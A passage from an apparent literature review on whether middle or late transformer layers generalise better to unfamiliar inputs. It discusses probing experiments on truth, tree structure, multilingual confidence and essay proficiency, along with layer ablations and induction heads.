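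It is less clear whether a transformer loses any information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) cites a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of last-layer states. Every earlier layer must then also determine the text, since the model computes the last layer from it. In exact arithmetic, the inequalities above therefore become equalities, and the hidden states as a whole contain the same information about the answer at every depth. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from the model's internal states.

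If the information is all still there, a fall in probe accuracy must come from what the probe can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are little help to someone who can't decode them. For a family 𝒱 of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, usable information is

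I_𝒱(H → Y) = (lowest average log loss without H) − (lowest average log loss with H)

where both terms use the best predictor in 𝒱. Decoding the messages increases this quantity. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, since it only makes existing information easier to use.

For example, a layer might compute whether two words match and write the result along a single direction, where a linear probe can read it. If a later layer shrinks that direction, as in the partly collapsed example, the result becomes harder to read again. Linearly usable information can therefore rise and then fall with depth, but the theory does not predict that it peaks in the middle layers or that the peak comes earlier for OOD inputs.

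### Next-token prediction

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list the usual conditions for neural collapse: few classes, equal numbers of examples per class, consistent labels, and training until the loss is close to zero. Next-token prediction meets none of them. TinyStories, the corpus they used, has 29,233 possible next tokens, while their widest models had 1,024 dimensions. Each token had about 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. More than half of the training sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continued with a comma.

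Such ambiguity rules out full collapse in a model that predicts well. For example, the model should give a comma a probability of about 75% after "Once upon a time" and perhaps 99% after some other text. Both texts belong to the class "followed by a comma", but their final hidden states must differ because the model cannot produce two different probabilities from the same state.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved a related minimum for a category of two tokens, a and b:

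D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

D is the average squared distance of the category's hidden states from their mean, and q is the average probability of a when the choice is between a and b. I is the information that context gives about this choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix. The states must spread out more when the choice depends more on context. This stops the category from shrinking to a point, though each token's own states could still do so. The bound is also loose. Abrahao tested the underlying inequality on 286 token pairs and it always held, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum it requires.

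Abrahao's measurements better show how far real models are from collapse. In 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 79–91% of the variance in the representations just before the last layer was between contexts with the same next token (69% in one atypical model). Full collapse would make this share zero. Since the main figures come from one layer, they don't show whether middle layers preserve more of this variation.

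Wu and Papyan nevertheless found a tendency towards collapse. They trained 230 small models with one to twelve layers, and the larger and longer-trained ones had lower within-class variability and lower loss on validation text. To separate the effects of collapse and size, they also compared 21 two-layer models that differed only in the order of their training data. Variability collapse explained 19% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.049), which is weak evidence, given that they tested seven measures. Agreement between the model's predictions and those of a nearest-mean classifier explained 49% (p = 0.0001).

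The trend with size may be partly an artefact of their measure, which divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means instead of the square. Doubling every vector therefore reduces the measure to a quarter without changing how the vectors are arranged. The class means did grow with model width and training. Abrahao reports that the same kind of measure produced a spurious trend in an earlier version of that work.

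If these correlations are real, more collapse goes with better generalisation to validation text from the same source as the training data. Wu and Papyan measured only the top layer and did not test OOD text, so their results neither support nor contradict the idea that late layers do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) provides some evidence against a tunnel in ordinary language modelling. It reports that in many open models, each layer improves next-token prediction by roughly the same factor, from the first layer to the last, which would not happen if the late layers only compressed.

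The design of a language model encourages its last layer to specialise in predicting the next token, because that layer's output goes only to the unembedding matrix. Later tokens can use a token's hidden states from every other layer, since attention in each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. Training can therefore reward a middle layer for keeping information that will help predict words several positions later, while the last layer only has to predict the next one. This would favour middle layers on many probing tasks, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

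*Layer by Layer* proposed a similar explanation after finding that, among the vision models it compared, only the one trained to predict the next part of an image did not improve steadily towards its last layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. In its tests of vision transformers, the last layers did worse as the test data differed more from the pretraining data, so that difference seems to matter too.

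Recent work on depth in transformers mostly doesn't address why later layers might generalise worse. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, showed in simplified transformers that several layers outperform one when the hidden variables behind the data form a tree-like hierarchy, and that intermediate layers help direct the flow of information. This explains a use for middle layers but doesn't imply that later ones generalise worse. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, tested OOD generalisation on sequences from an artificial grammar. Layers became more specialised during training as generalisation improved, but this correlation doesn't show which layers were responsible.

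Some unfamiliar inputs, such as puzzles with longer chains than those in training, may need the late layers more. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that pretrained models generally used more of their depth to combine information across tokens when a puzzle involved a longer chain of family relations.

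## Probes on frozen language models

Much of the evidence about middle layers in language models comes from experiments with linear probes. Many of these are transfer tests, in which researchers train a probe on one part of a new data set and test it on the rest. For example, they might train a probe to tell praise from complaint on half of a set of German film reviews, then test it on the other half. The language model had no special training for this task, so the result shows how useful its hidden states are for a new purpose. It doesn't show how well the probe would work on unfamiliar inputs, because the training and test reviews are the same kind of text.

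In an OOD test, the probe would learn from English reviews and then classify German ones. The ABBA probes, which have to recognise a pattern in new words, are also OOD tests. A layer can do well in a transfer test but fail an OOD test, for example if it represents praise along different directions in English and German. A probe fitted to either language will then work for that language but not for the other.

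### Transfer to new tasks

In *Layer by Layer*, intermediate layers outperformed the last layer by up to 16% in transfer tests. The 32 tasks involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking them by relevance, using the hidden states of one layer at a time. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The smallest average gain was 2%. The pattern appeared in Pythia and Llama 3, which are ordinary language models, and in BERT, which reads a text in both directions. It also appeared in Mamba, which has no attention, so attention alone can't be the cause.

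To find out what distinguishes the middle layers, *Layer by Layer* compares layers on three kinds of measure. Entropy measures how widely the hidden states spread out. Let the rows of a matrix Z be the states of the tokens in one text, and let pᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue of ZZᵀ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. Then

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

S is 0.69 if the states spread equally along two directions, and 0.06 if 99% of the spread lies along one of them. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps from one token's state to the next, so it is zero when the states lie along a straight line. The invariance measures are based on whether two copies of a text with different small errors, such as swapped characters, stay closer to each other than to other texts.

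In models that predict the next token, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, while BERT changes less with depth. It isn't obvious why this dip should help. *Layer by Layer* suggests that these layers discard noise and keep what matters, but also proves that low entropy across a set of texts limits how well a layer can score on one of the invariance measures. Perhaps the tokens within each text become more alike while different texts stay apart. Of the three kinds of measure, invariance comes closest to OOD generalisation, though a layer can place two misspelt copies of a text close together without supporting a classifier trained only on clean text.

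Odonnat and colleagues compared eight places inside each block where a probe can be attached. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations, over 54,000 of them on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The best fixed choice for language models was the output of the normalisation step just before the feedforward part. This step rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Probes attached there at 60% depth recovered on average 86% of the gain available from the best combination of layer and place.

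| Accuracy (%) over 24 tasks | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised, 60% depth | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Depth alone accounts for little of this improvement. Across the nine models, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream added about 0.5 points, while using the normalised vector at the same depth added 2.4. Even the best residual-stream layer, chosen separately for each model, recovered only 39% of the available gain. Normalisation mostly rescales information already in the residual stream, so much of the improvement seems to come from how that information is represented. Depth still matters after normalisation, since intermediate layers beat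 the last one in all nine models. The 86% is probably a little high, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the location after seeing test results from the same models and tasks.

They did not test the language models under distribution shift. The 24 tasks cover 31 languages, some of which must be rare in pretraining text, but they trained and tested each probe on the same task. The finding that the choice of location matters more when transfer is harder comes from their vision models. Across 18 image data sets, the gain from the best location had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the difficulty of transfer. They measured difficulty by the error rate of a probe on the last layer, which builds in some of this correlation. If the last layer already scores 99%, no other location can gain more than one point. The tests on corrupted photographs are stronger evidence, because extra room for improvement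 would not by itself move the best depth towards earlier layers.

They also probed a vision model before and after fine-tuning it on new data. When the new data were very different from the pretraining data, intermediate layers did best before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. The last layers' disadvantage depended on what the model had learned to do. However, the fine-tuned model was tested on data like those used in fine-tuning, and the tunnel in image classifiers did no harm on familiar data either.

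### A truth probe and the word "not"

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) includes an OOD test of whether language models represent statements as true or false. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478. For the OOD test, they ran the same probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

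The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On plain statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they nearly always gave the false statement the higher score. Probes from the middle layers classified the negated statements well.

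A score near 0 means that the early layers hold very reliable information about something other than truth. The likeliest candidate in these sentences is whether the city belongs to the country:

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

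A probe trained on the plain statements could be detecting either matching or truth, because the two always coincide there. They differ in negated statements, which can therefore show which one the probe detects.

A simple model shows what happens when a layer represents both. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let m be +1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. Suppose a layer represents truth with strength a and matching with strength b, along perpendicular directions and with equal noise. A probe trained on plain statements will then weight each feature in proportion to its strength, which gives the score

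a²t + b²m

In negated statements m = −t, so the score becomes

(a² − b²)t

The probe transfers if a is larger than b, performs at chance if they are equal, and gets the answers backwards if b is larger. Poulis and colleagues measured the shares of truth-related variance along two directions, a general one that tracks truth regardless of negation and one that flips with negation. These shares are close to a² and b². At layer 7, they were about 0.10 and 0.38, so the probe should get the answers backwards, and it did. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction had the larger share. The changeover should therefore come near layer 12, which fits the observed recovery in the middle layers. This also helps explain why Bürger and colleagues (2024), who studied only layer 12, concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. According to Poulis and colleagues,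 that subspace is a transitional stage.

Probes still generalise well after the middle layers. At layer 25, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to negated statements and to conjunctions of two statements. The same was true at the four depths between 60% and 90% that Poulis and colleagues compared, and in the three other models they tested. Truth directions from different late layers were also more similar to each other than those from early layers were, which suggests that the representation stabilises.

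The truth probes' ID accuracy is high from layer 4, while their OOD accuracy starts near zero, rises and stays high. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the image classifiers, where Uselis and Oh found intermediate layers less sensitive to shifts than the penultimate one. The probe results are strong evidence that middle layers generalise better than early ones, but they give no sign that late layers generalise worse. The difference between early and middle layers is specific to OOD inputs, since all these layers do equally well on plain statements.

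Some probes on late layers transfer surprisingly well to other kinds of statement. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the plain, negated and conjoined statements about cities. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt began with a question about whether the statement was correct. The best depth for a truth probe also depends on the task. Probes could detect truth in arithmetic only at much later layers than in simple facts, so someone who studied only sums might conclude that the late layers matter most.

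Counting was harder. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the hidden states did contain readable information about their truth, but in a different form. When the lists had two cities, the model could compare each with the country and avoid counting. The difficulty began with three. (Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out an effect of length.)

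Probes also depend on the wording of the prompt. Probes trained on bare statements had very different directions from those trained on the same statements preceded by a question about correctness, and for simple facts the two directions were almost perpendicular. The probes trained on bare statements also performed much worse at some layers when the question was included. Probes at a layer that works well for negation may therefore fail when only the surrounding instructions change.

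### Deeper trees

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, changed the size of a structure instead of the wording. They showed models a small tree of numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. Then they took the hidden states for the nodes in the model's answer and trained two probes. One predicted the distance between two nodes, which is the number of links between them, and the other predicted a node's depth below the root. The distance probe learns a projection B such that

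‖Bx₁ − Bx₂‖ ≈ distance

where x₁ and x₂ are the two nodes' hidden states, reduced to ten dimensions. The training trees had one or two levels below the root, and the OOD trees had three or four.

In a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, the distance and depth probes both did best on familiar trees at about layers 25 to 35 of 48. On the deeper trees, predicted and true distances remained highly correlated in the middle-to-late layers, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3 across the layers. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the model can represent distance by placing neighbouring nodes close together, whereas representing depth requires a stable reference to the root.

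A high correlation doesn't require accurate predictions. A probe that predicted exactly half of every true distance would have a perfect correlation. The squared errors were noticeably larger on the deeper trees, where two nodes can be up to eight links apart instead of four.

The distance probe may also rely on each node's position in the written answer rather than on the tree. On a shortest path, nodes three places apart in the answer are three links apart in the tree, so a probe that recovered positions could predict distances in trees of any size. This shortcut would work for half of the questions. In the other half, paths could double back, and it would sometimes fail. A probe using position would also beat the baseline that Dawes and colleagues used, which shuffled the nodes. Depth, which failed to transfer, cannot be predicted as exactly from position.

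Even without this problem, the result would support a broad range of layers, from the middle to fairly late in the network, rather than the middle alone.

### Confidence in other languages

A probe can also estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained such probes on questions and answers in French and tested them in five other languages. Their probe doesn't choose a single layer. It takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers and applies a linear classifier to the result:

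h̄ = Σₗ αₗhₗ, confidence = σ(v·h̄ + b)

The weights αₗ add up to 1, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns v, b and the weights during training, so it can give more weight to the most useful layers.

They also trained probes directly on each test language, which shows how much of any drop in score comes from the change of language and how much from a lack of information that a probe can read in the hidden states. The scores below are for probes on Qwen3 8B's hidden states at the end of each answer to a short factual question.

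| Test language | AUROC, probe trained on French | AUROC, probe trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The French probe scored 0.82 on French. It scored almost as high in Spanish and Russian, but much lower in Japanese. The automatic judge that marked the answers was less reliable in Japanese, but this can't explain the gap, since a probe trained with the same kind of labels reached 0.87. The hidden states contained the information, but the French probe couldn't extract it. On a second set of questions, adapted from exams, the gap in Japanese was only 0.07.

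To see which layers mattered, Kyriakou and colleagues set the weights of three neighbouring layers to zero and rescaled the others. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, but removing later layers sometimes improved its results in the new languages. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned details specific to French from the later layers. This is some evidence that late layers can harm OOD performance, at least when a probe learns from them.

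The comparison with French gives less support for a special role for the middle layers. Removing them lowered AUROC by about the same amount in French as in the other languages, so they matter for ranking right answers above wrong ones in any language. Removing them damaged calibration more in the new languages than in French. Calibration requires that answers given 70% confidence be right about 70% of the time, so it also depends on how often the model is right in each language. Qwen3 8B answered 26% of the short factual questions correctly in English and 12% in Japanese. A probe that had learned the French success rate of 18% would therefore be badly calibrated in both, even if the layers represented confidence in the same way.

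The learned weights are weak evidence of where the information is, since a probe with equal weights on all layers did about as well. The residual stream makes the hidden states of neighbouring layers similar, so many different weightings can recover the same signal. Performance dropped most for both types of probe when Kyriakou and colleagues removed the same middle layers, so the pattern seems to come from the hidden states.

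### Essays from an unfamiliar source

Probes for language proficiency provide the clearest counter-evidence. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine sources in seven languages, each graded on a European scale from beginner to near-native. They trained five kinds of probe on every fifth layer of seven embedding models, which are language models adapted to represent a whole text as one vector. They held out a fifth of the pooled essays for the ID test and an entire source for the OOD test.

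They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the grades and 0 for chance agreement. For comparison, they trained a classifier on three surface features (essay length, sentence length and word length).

| Average agreement | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
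| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On familiar sources, the middle layers were consistently best. On new sources, most of the probes' advantage over the surface features disappeared, and the best layer varied irregularly between models and kinds of probe. There was therefore little reason to expect a layer chosen from the in-distribution results to be the best one for essays from new sources.

Selecting the best layer after the OOD test would also be misleading. One probe on Qwen3 8B had an OOD score of 0.512 at its best layer and 0.396 on average across layers, a difference of 0.116. On ID essays, the difference was 0.068. Irregular scores across layers can also produce a high maximum, so the larger OOD difference does not necessarily show a stronger effect of depth.

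Part of the fall comes from the data rather than the models. The sources differed in their topics and grading methods, and some had very few essays at certain levels. Of the 806 Italian essays, only two were above the third of the five levels. A probe trained on eight sources could not learn how the ninth was graded. But this affects every layer, so if the middle layers represented proficiency more generally, they should still have done better than the others.

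In Qwen3 4B, linear regression probes for proficiency did worse in the later layers, and after about layer 25 nothing they learned carried over to new sources. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan take this as a sign that the model changes from a linear to a non-linear representation of proficiency. The probes may also have overfitted, since they had 2,560 features and fewer than 5,000 training essays. The study used embedding models, whose last layer has had extra training to summarise texts, so the late layers of an ordinary language model might behave differently.

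### Last-layer states on harder tasks

Late layers can also react to difficult inputs in a way that accuracy scores don't capture. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how much of the last hidden state is concentrated in a few coordinates. Their main measure is

energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates)

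In a vector of ten equal numbers, the largest 10% of coordinates account for 10% of the energy (the sum of squares). If one number is three times as large as each of the other nine, that coordinate accounts for half of the energy.

Harder tasks produced more concentrated states. This held for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, multiple-choice questions with five or ten extra wrong options, contexts that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer texts. The effect was noisy for single questions but clear across data sets. When Jin and colleagues lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the states in the intermediate layers changed little, while those in the final layers diverged sharply. On other tasks, they also found the trend in the intermediate layers, but it was weaker and less consistent.

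The tests on pretrained models varied difficulty, although the title suggests that distribution shift causes the concentration. A hard algebra problem may resemble thousands of pages in the pretraining data. The tests of difficulty also overlap, because extra answer options make a prompt longer, and longer prompts were themselves associated with more concentrated states. Jin and colleagues controlled what was familiar only in a small model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. In that model, states first became more concentrated during training and then spread out as the model mastered its training data, but states for unfamiliar combinations of rules remained relatively concentrated.

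The last layers respond more to difficulty than the middle ones, at least when the text gets longer. They haven't necessarily lost information, since a vector can be concentrated in a few coordinates and still carry everything a probe needs. Stability isn't always an advantage either, because a layer that represented two different inputs identically would be perfectly stable but useless to a probe if the inputs had different answers.

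### What the model uses

Even when a probe works under a shift, it shows only that the information is readable. Researchers choose the probe's direction v to fit their labels, and the model's own weights need not respond to that direction. Suppose a later layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix M, and that Mv = 0. Then, for any number c,

M(h + cv) = Mh

Changing c changes the probe's prediction but has no effect on this layer. If the same is true of the remaining layers and the unembedding matrix, the model's answer doesn't depend on the information. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their truth probes with the model's answers, so their results don't rule this out.

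The early layers may do essential work on negated statements despite the inverted answers. To judge "Paris is not in Australia", a model presumably has to compare the city with the country before it applies the "not".

The weight ablation in *Shared Doubt* can't settle the matter because it changed what the probe received after the model had produced its answer. Dawes and colleagues did intervene in the model, at layer 31. They removed the part of each hidden state that lay in the directions found by their distance and depth probes, then let the model answer again. On the tree task, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions in which the hidden states varied most during the model's reasoning. On school mathematics problems, removing the probe directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the same number of random directions.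 For a chat model of similar size, the losses were 33.8 and 6.2 points.

The result was less clear for finding the common ancestor of two nodes in larger sets of trees. Removing the probe directions preserved 52% of the model's correct answers, compared with 73% when random directions were removed. But removing the probe directions also corrected some mistakes, so the net change in accuracy was smaller.

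These interventions suggest that the models use at least some of what the probes found. However, the main tree experiment used trees no deeper than those in the probes' training data. Testing whether the model relies more on these directions when trees are unfamiliar would require removing the directions for both shallow and deep trees and comparing the losses.

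## Applying a rule to new symbols, and the layers this needs

Abstract rules allow a cleaner test than essays or statements about cities, because a researcher can replace every symbol without changing the rule. If removing a model's middle layers stopped it from completing the pattern ABBA with unfamiliar tokens but not with familiar ones, those layers would matter specifically for OOD generalisation, as the claim requires. Several experiments include parts of this test, but none includes all of it.

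### One rule in two vocabularies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether pretrained models represent a rule in the same way when its words change. They chose six rules with four symbols each (AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB) and wrote 20 sequences for each rule in each of two vocabularies. Each sequence contains two complete examples of the rule and the first three words of a third. For example, an ABBA sequence could be "cat dog dog cat, sun hat hat sun, pen cup cup", with "pen" as the missing word.

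At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the rule from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on sequences in the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged the two results. The probe's input was the layer's update, Δₗ = aₗ + mₗ, instead of the hidden state. In Qwen3 8B, the main model, accuracy was highest for updates from the middle layers. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed a similar rise in accuracy, though it occurred at different layers and the pattern in Gemma 3 12B was less regular.

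The last three words of a sequence partly reveal the answer. "Pen cup cup" has the form ABB, which leaves only ABBA and ABBB. A probe that could detect only which of these three words match would therefore narrow six rules down to two and score about 50%, compared with 17% for guessing. To do better, it needs information from the completed examples, which the model has to use to infer a rule.

Their other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), doesn't involve a probe. For each vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues made a table of how similar the hidden states of every pair of sequences were at a given layer. With K and L as the two tables after centring,

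CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It rose in roughly the same layers as the probe's accuracy.

High CKA is weaker evidence than a probe that transfers, because the two tables can match even if the layer represents the rules along different directions in each vocabulary. The sequences for CKA also mixed three-symbol rules such as ABA with four-symbol rules such as ABAB. A layer that represented only length would group these sequences the same way in both vocabularies, which would raise CKA. The probe results don't have this problem because the probe's rules all have four symbols.

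As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to identify the last visible word from the same updates. These probes did worse in the middle layers, which they interpret as a shift from words to relations. But a layer's update can omit a word that the residual stream already contains, so the word may still be easy to read from the hidden state. The model must keep its words available somewhere, because it has to answer "pen" and not "A".

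### Removing heads and layers

To find out whether the models use these layers, Zhang and colleagues first scored each attention head. While a model answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they recorded the size of each head's output at every generated token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two current values give about the next two. They divided this information into parts, including composition, which is available only from both heads together, and preservation, which is available from either head alone. A head's score is its average composition minus its average preservation. In Qwen3 8B, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle layers.

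They then removed more and more heads and measured accuracy on GSM8K. In all five models, accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-scoring heads first than when they removed the lowest-scoring ones first. Removing heads at random usually gave a result between the two. They show these results as curves and give no accuracy figures.

Removing heads at random controls for the number removed but not for their depth, so high-scoring heads outside the middle layers might matter just as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of head alternate through the intermediate layers, so that model's result provides little evidence about a single middle block.

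For whole layers, Zhang and colleagues measured a change inside the model instead of a loss of accuracy. After removing layer s, they calculated how far the update of a later layer l had moved:

D(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δₗ′‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where Δₗ′ is the update after the removal. If a later layer normally adds a vector of length 10 and the removal changes that vector by 4, D is 0.4. Removing middle layers generally caused the largest changes. They also had a large effect when Zhang and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model read the question, so what the middle layers write at that stage influences the words generated later.

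D doesn't show whether the answer became wrong, since a later update can change without affecting the output.

A larger problem is that neither experiment compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. The head removals used only GSM8K, and the layer removals did not compare the two vocabularies. The word sequences could not have been a real OOD test anyway, because "cat" and "oil" are both common in pretraining text. The removals therefore suggest that mathematical reasoning depends on certain heads, many of them in the middle layers, but they do not show whether models rely on those heads more when the symbols are new.

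### The cost of removing early layers

Transformers can often work without one of their middle layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted individual layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept most of their accuracy unless the change affected the first or last layers. They proposed that the first layers assemble pieces of words and the last layers turn the result into a choice of token.

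In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of dependence in newer models. They bypassed one layer at a time and recorded the rise in loss, which they call the layer's necessity. They also fine-tuned each model and measured how much each layer's weights changed, which they call plasticity. In every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers' rankings by necessity and by plasticity were negatively correlated. Bypassing early layers did the most damage, while late layers changed most in fine-tuning. The first layer accounted for much of the necessity, but the correlation stayed negative without that layer. The correlation was close to zero in the two largest transformers, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters.

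State-space models carry a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. In Mamba and similar models, the correlation between a layer's necessity (how hard it was to remove) and how much it changed in fine-tuning was mostly positive. Zamba2 combines state-space and attention blocks. Its attention blocks make up 16.7% of the layers and accounted for 36.3% of the change in fine-tuning, but only 10.4% of the necessity.

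Bypassing is a causal test, and ranking methods that need less computation did not always match its results. In transformers, rankings based on gradients were fairly close to the bypass ranking, while those based on the size of a layer's activations were closer to plasticity. A model therefore does not necessarily depend on a layer with large activations. The opposition between necessity and plasticity was more robust. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, but the sign of the correlation stayed the same when Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned 13 of the models with all their weights free to change.

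A missing early update is costly partly because it alters the input to nearly every later layer. Abbes and colleagues make this argument with a linear approximation, in which the update from layer l reaches the output multiplied by

(I + J_L) … (I + Jₗ₊₂)(I + Jₗ₊₁)

Here L is the last layer, I is the identity matrix and Jⱼ describes how layer j's update responds to a small change in its input. The product can shrink a change as well as magnify it, so early layers do not necessarily matter most.

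These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who excluded the first and last layers when they removed heads, and measured disturbance instead of loss when they removed whole layers. Together, the results show that which layers matter depends on the measure. Abbes and colleagues did not compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

### How two layers copy unseen tokens

Song and colleagues explain in more detail how a model can apply a rule to new tokens. Their rule is simple: if a sequence starts to repeat, continue it as before. After "A B C … A B", the next token should be C, whatever A, B and C are. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head, and it relies on another head in an earlier layer:

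1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head looks back one position from each token. At C, it adds information about B, so that C's hidden state now represents "C, preceded by B".
2. In the later layer, the induction head starts from the latest token, which is B, and searches for a position marked "preceded by B".
3. It finds C and copies it towards the output, which makes C the most likely next token.

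The induction head only has to match two identical tokens, so the model needs no information about what usually follows B.

In mathematical terms, let x be the vector of the latest token and y the vector of the token before C. The previous-token head multiplies y by a matrix W_OV and adds the result to C's hidden state. The induction head then compares x with that state by means of another matrix, W_QK, so the part of its attention score that depends on the mark is

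xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

If W_QK W_OV is close to λI, a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the score is about λxᵀy. For vectors of equal length, this is largest when x and y point in the same direction, as they do when they represent the same token.

To see how this develops, Song and colleagues trained very small transformers with one attention head per layer and no feedforward parts. Their vocabulary had 64 tokens, some much more common than others. Each sequence contained a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens among random tokens. In the OOD test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

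A one-layer model learned only how common each token was, even after 20,000 training steps. A two-layer model also started this way, but at around step 2,000 its errors on both ID and OOD sequences dropped sharply, and W_QK W_OV developed the strong diagonal that matching requires. The second layer was therefore necessary for copying familiar kinds of sequence as well as for OOD generalisation. Copying depends on performing two operations in order, which doesn't require a middle layer.

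Large pretrained models have many heads of both types. Song and colleagues propose that these heads communicate through a small shared set of directions in the residual stream, which they call a bridge subspace. They estimated it by combining the W_QK matrices of the strongest induction heads and taking the main directions, whose number was usually about 5% of the model's dimensions (200 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B). They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores in two ways. One edit limited these heads' attention calculations to the bridge directions, and the other removed only those directions from the calculations.

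The models copied random tokens almost as well as before with only the bridge directions, but much less accurately without them. The drop is not very surprising, because the directions came from some of the same matrices that the edit changed. It is more informative that 5% of the dimensions were enough. Song and colleagues also found that swapping W_QK matrices among the induction heads did little harm, while replacing them with matrices from other heads did much more. Induction heads in different layers therefore seem to read the marks in a similar form.

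### Removing induction heads from pretrained models

Song and colleagues also made the closest available comparison between removals on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one task, a model is given "Then, Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to" and should assign a higher probability to "Matthew" than to "Anna" as the next word. In the unfamiliar version, "&^" and "#$" replace the names. Another task gives 20 examples of objects labelled as sports, plants or animals, and the unfamiliar version replaces these labels with arbitrary symbols.

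They removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores by setting their attention to zero. Accuracy on the symbol versions fell much further than when they removed 50 random heads, whereas accuracy on the ordinary versions hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the induction heads were specifically important for symbols. Their explanation is that the models can rely on memorised knowledge for ordinary prompts but also need the induction heads for symbols. Alternatively, the symbol versions may simply be harder, and damage of any kind may affect hard questions first.

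A test with mathematics problems helps evaluate this second explanation. Song and colleagues turned 12 GSM8K questions into templates and filled them with new numbers and with strings such as "@%" in place of names and objects. Ten worked solutions came before the question in both the ordinary and the symbol version. The contrast below is the loss on symbol questions minus the loss on ordinary ones.

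| Induction heads removed | GSM8K (%) | Symbol version (%) | GSM8K loss | Symbol loss | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B: none | 59 | 87 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 21 | 53 | 38 | 34 | −4 |
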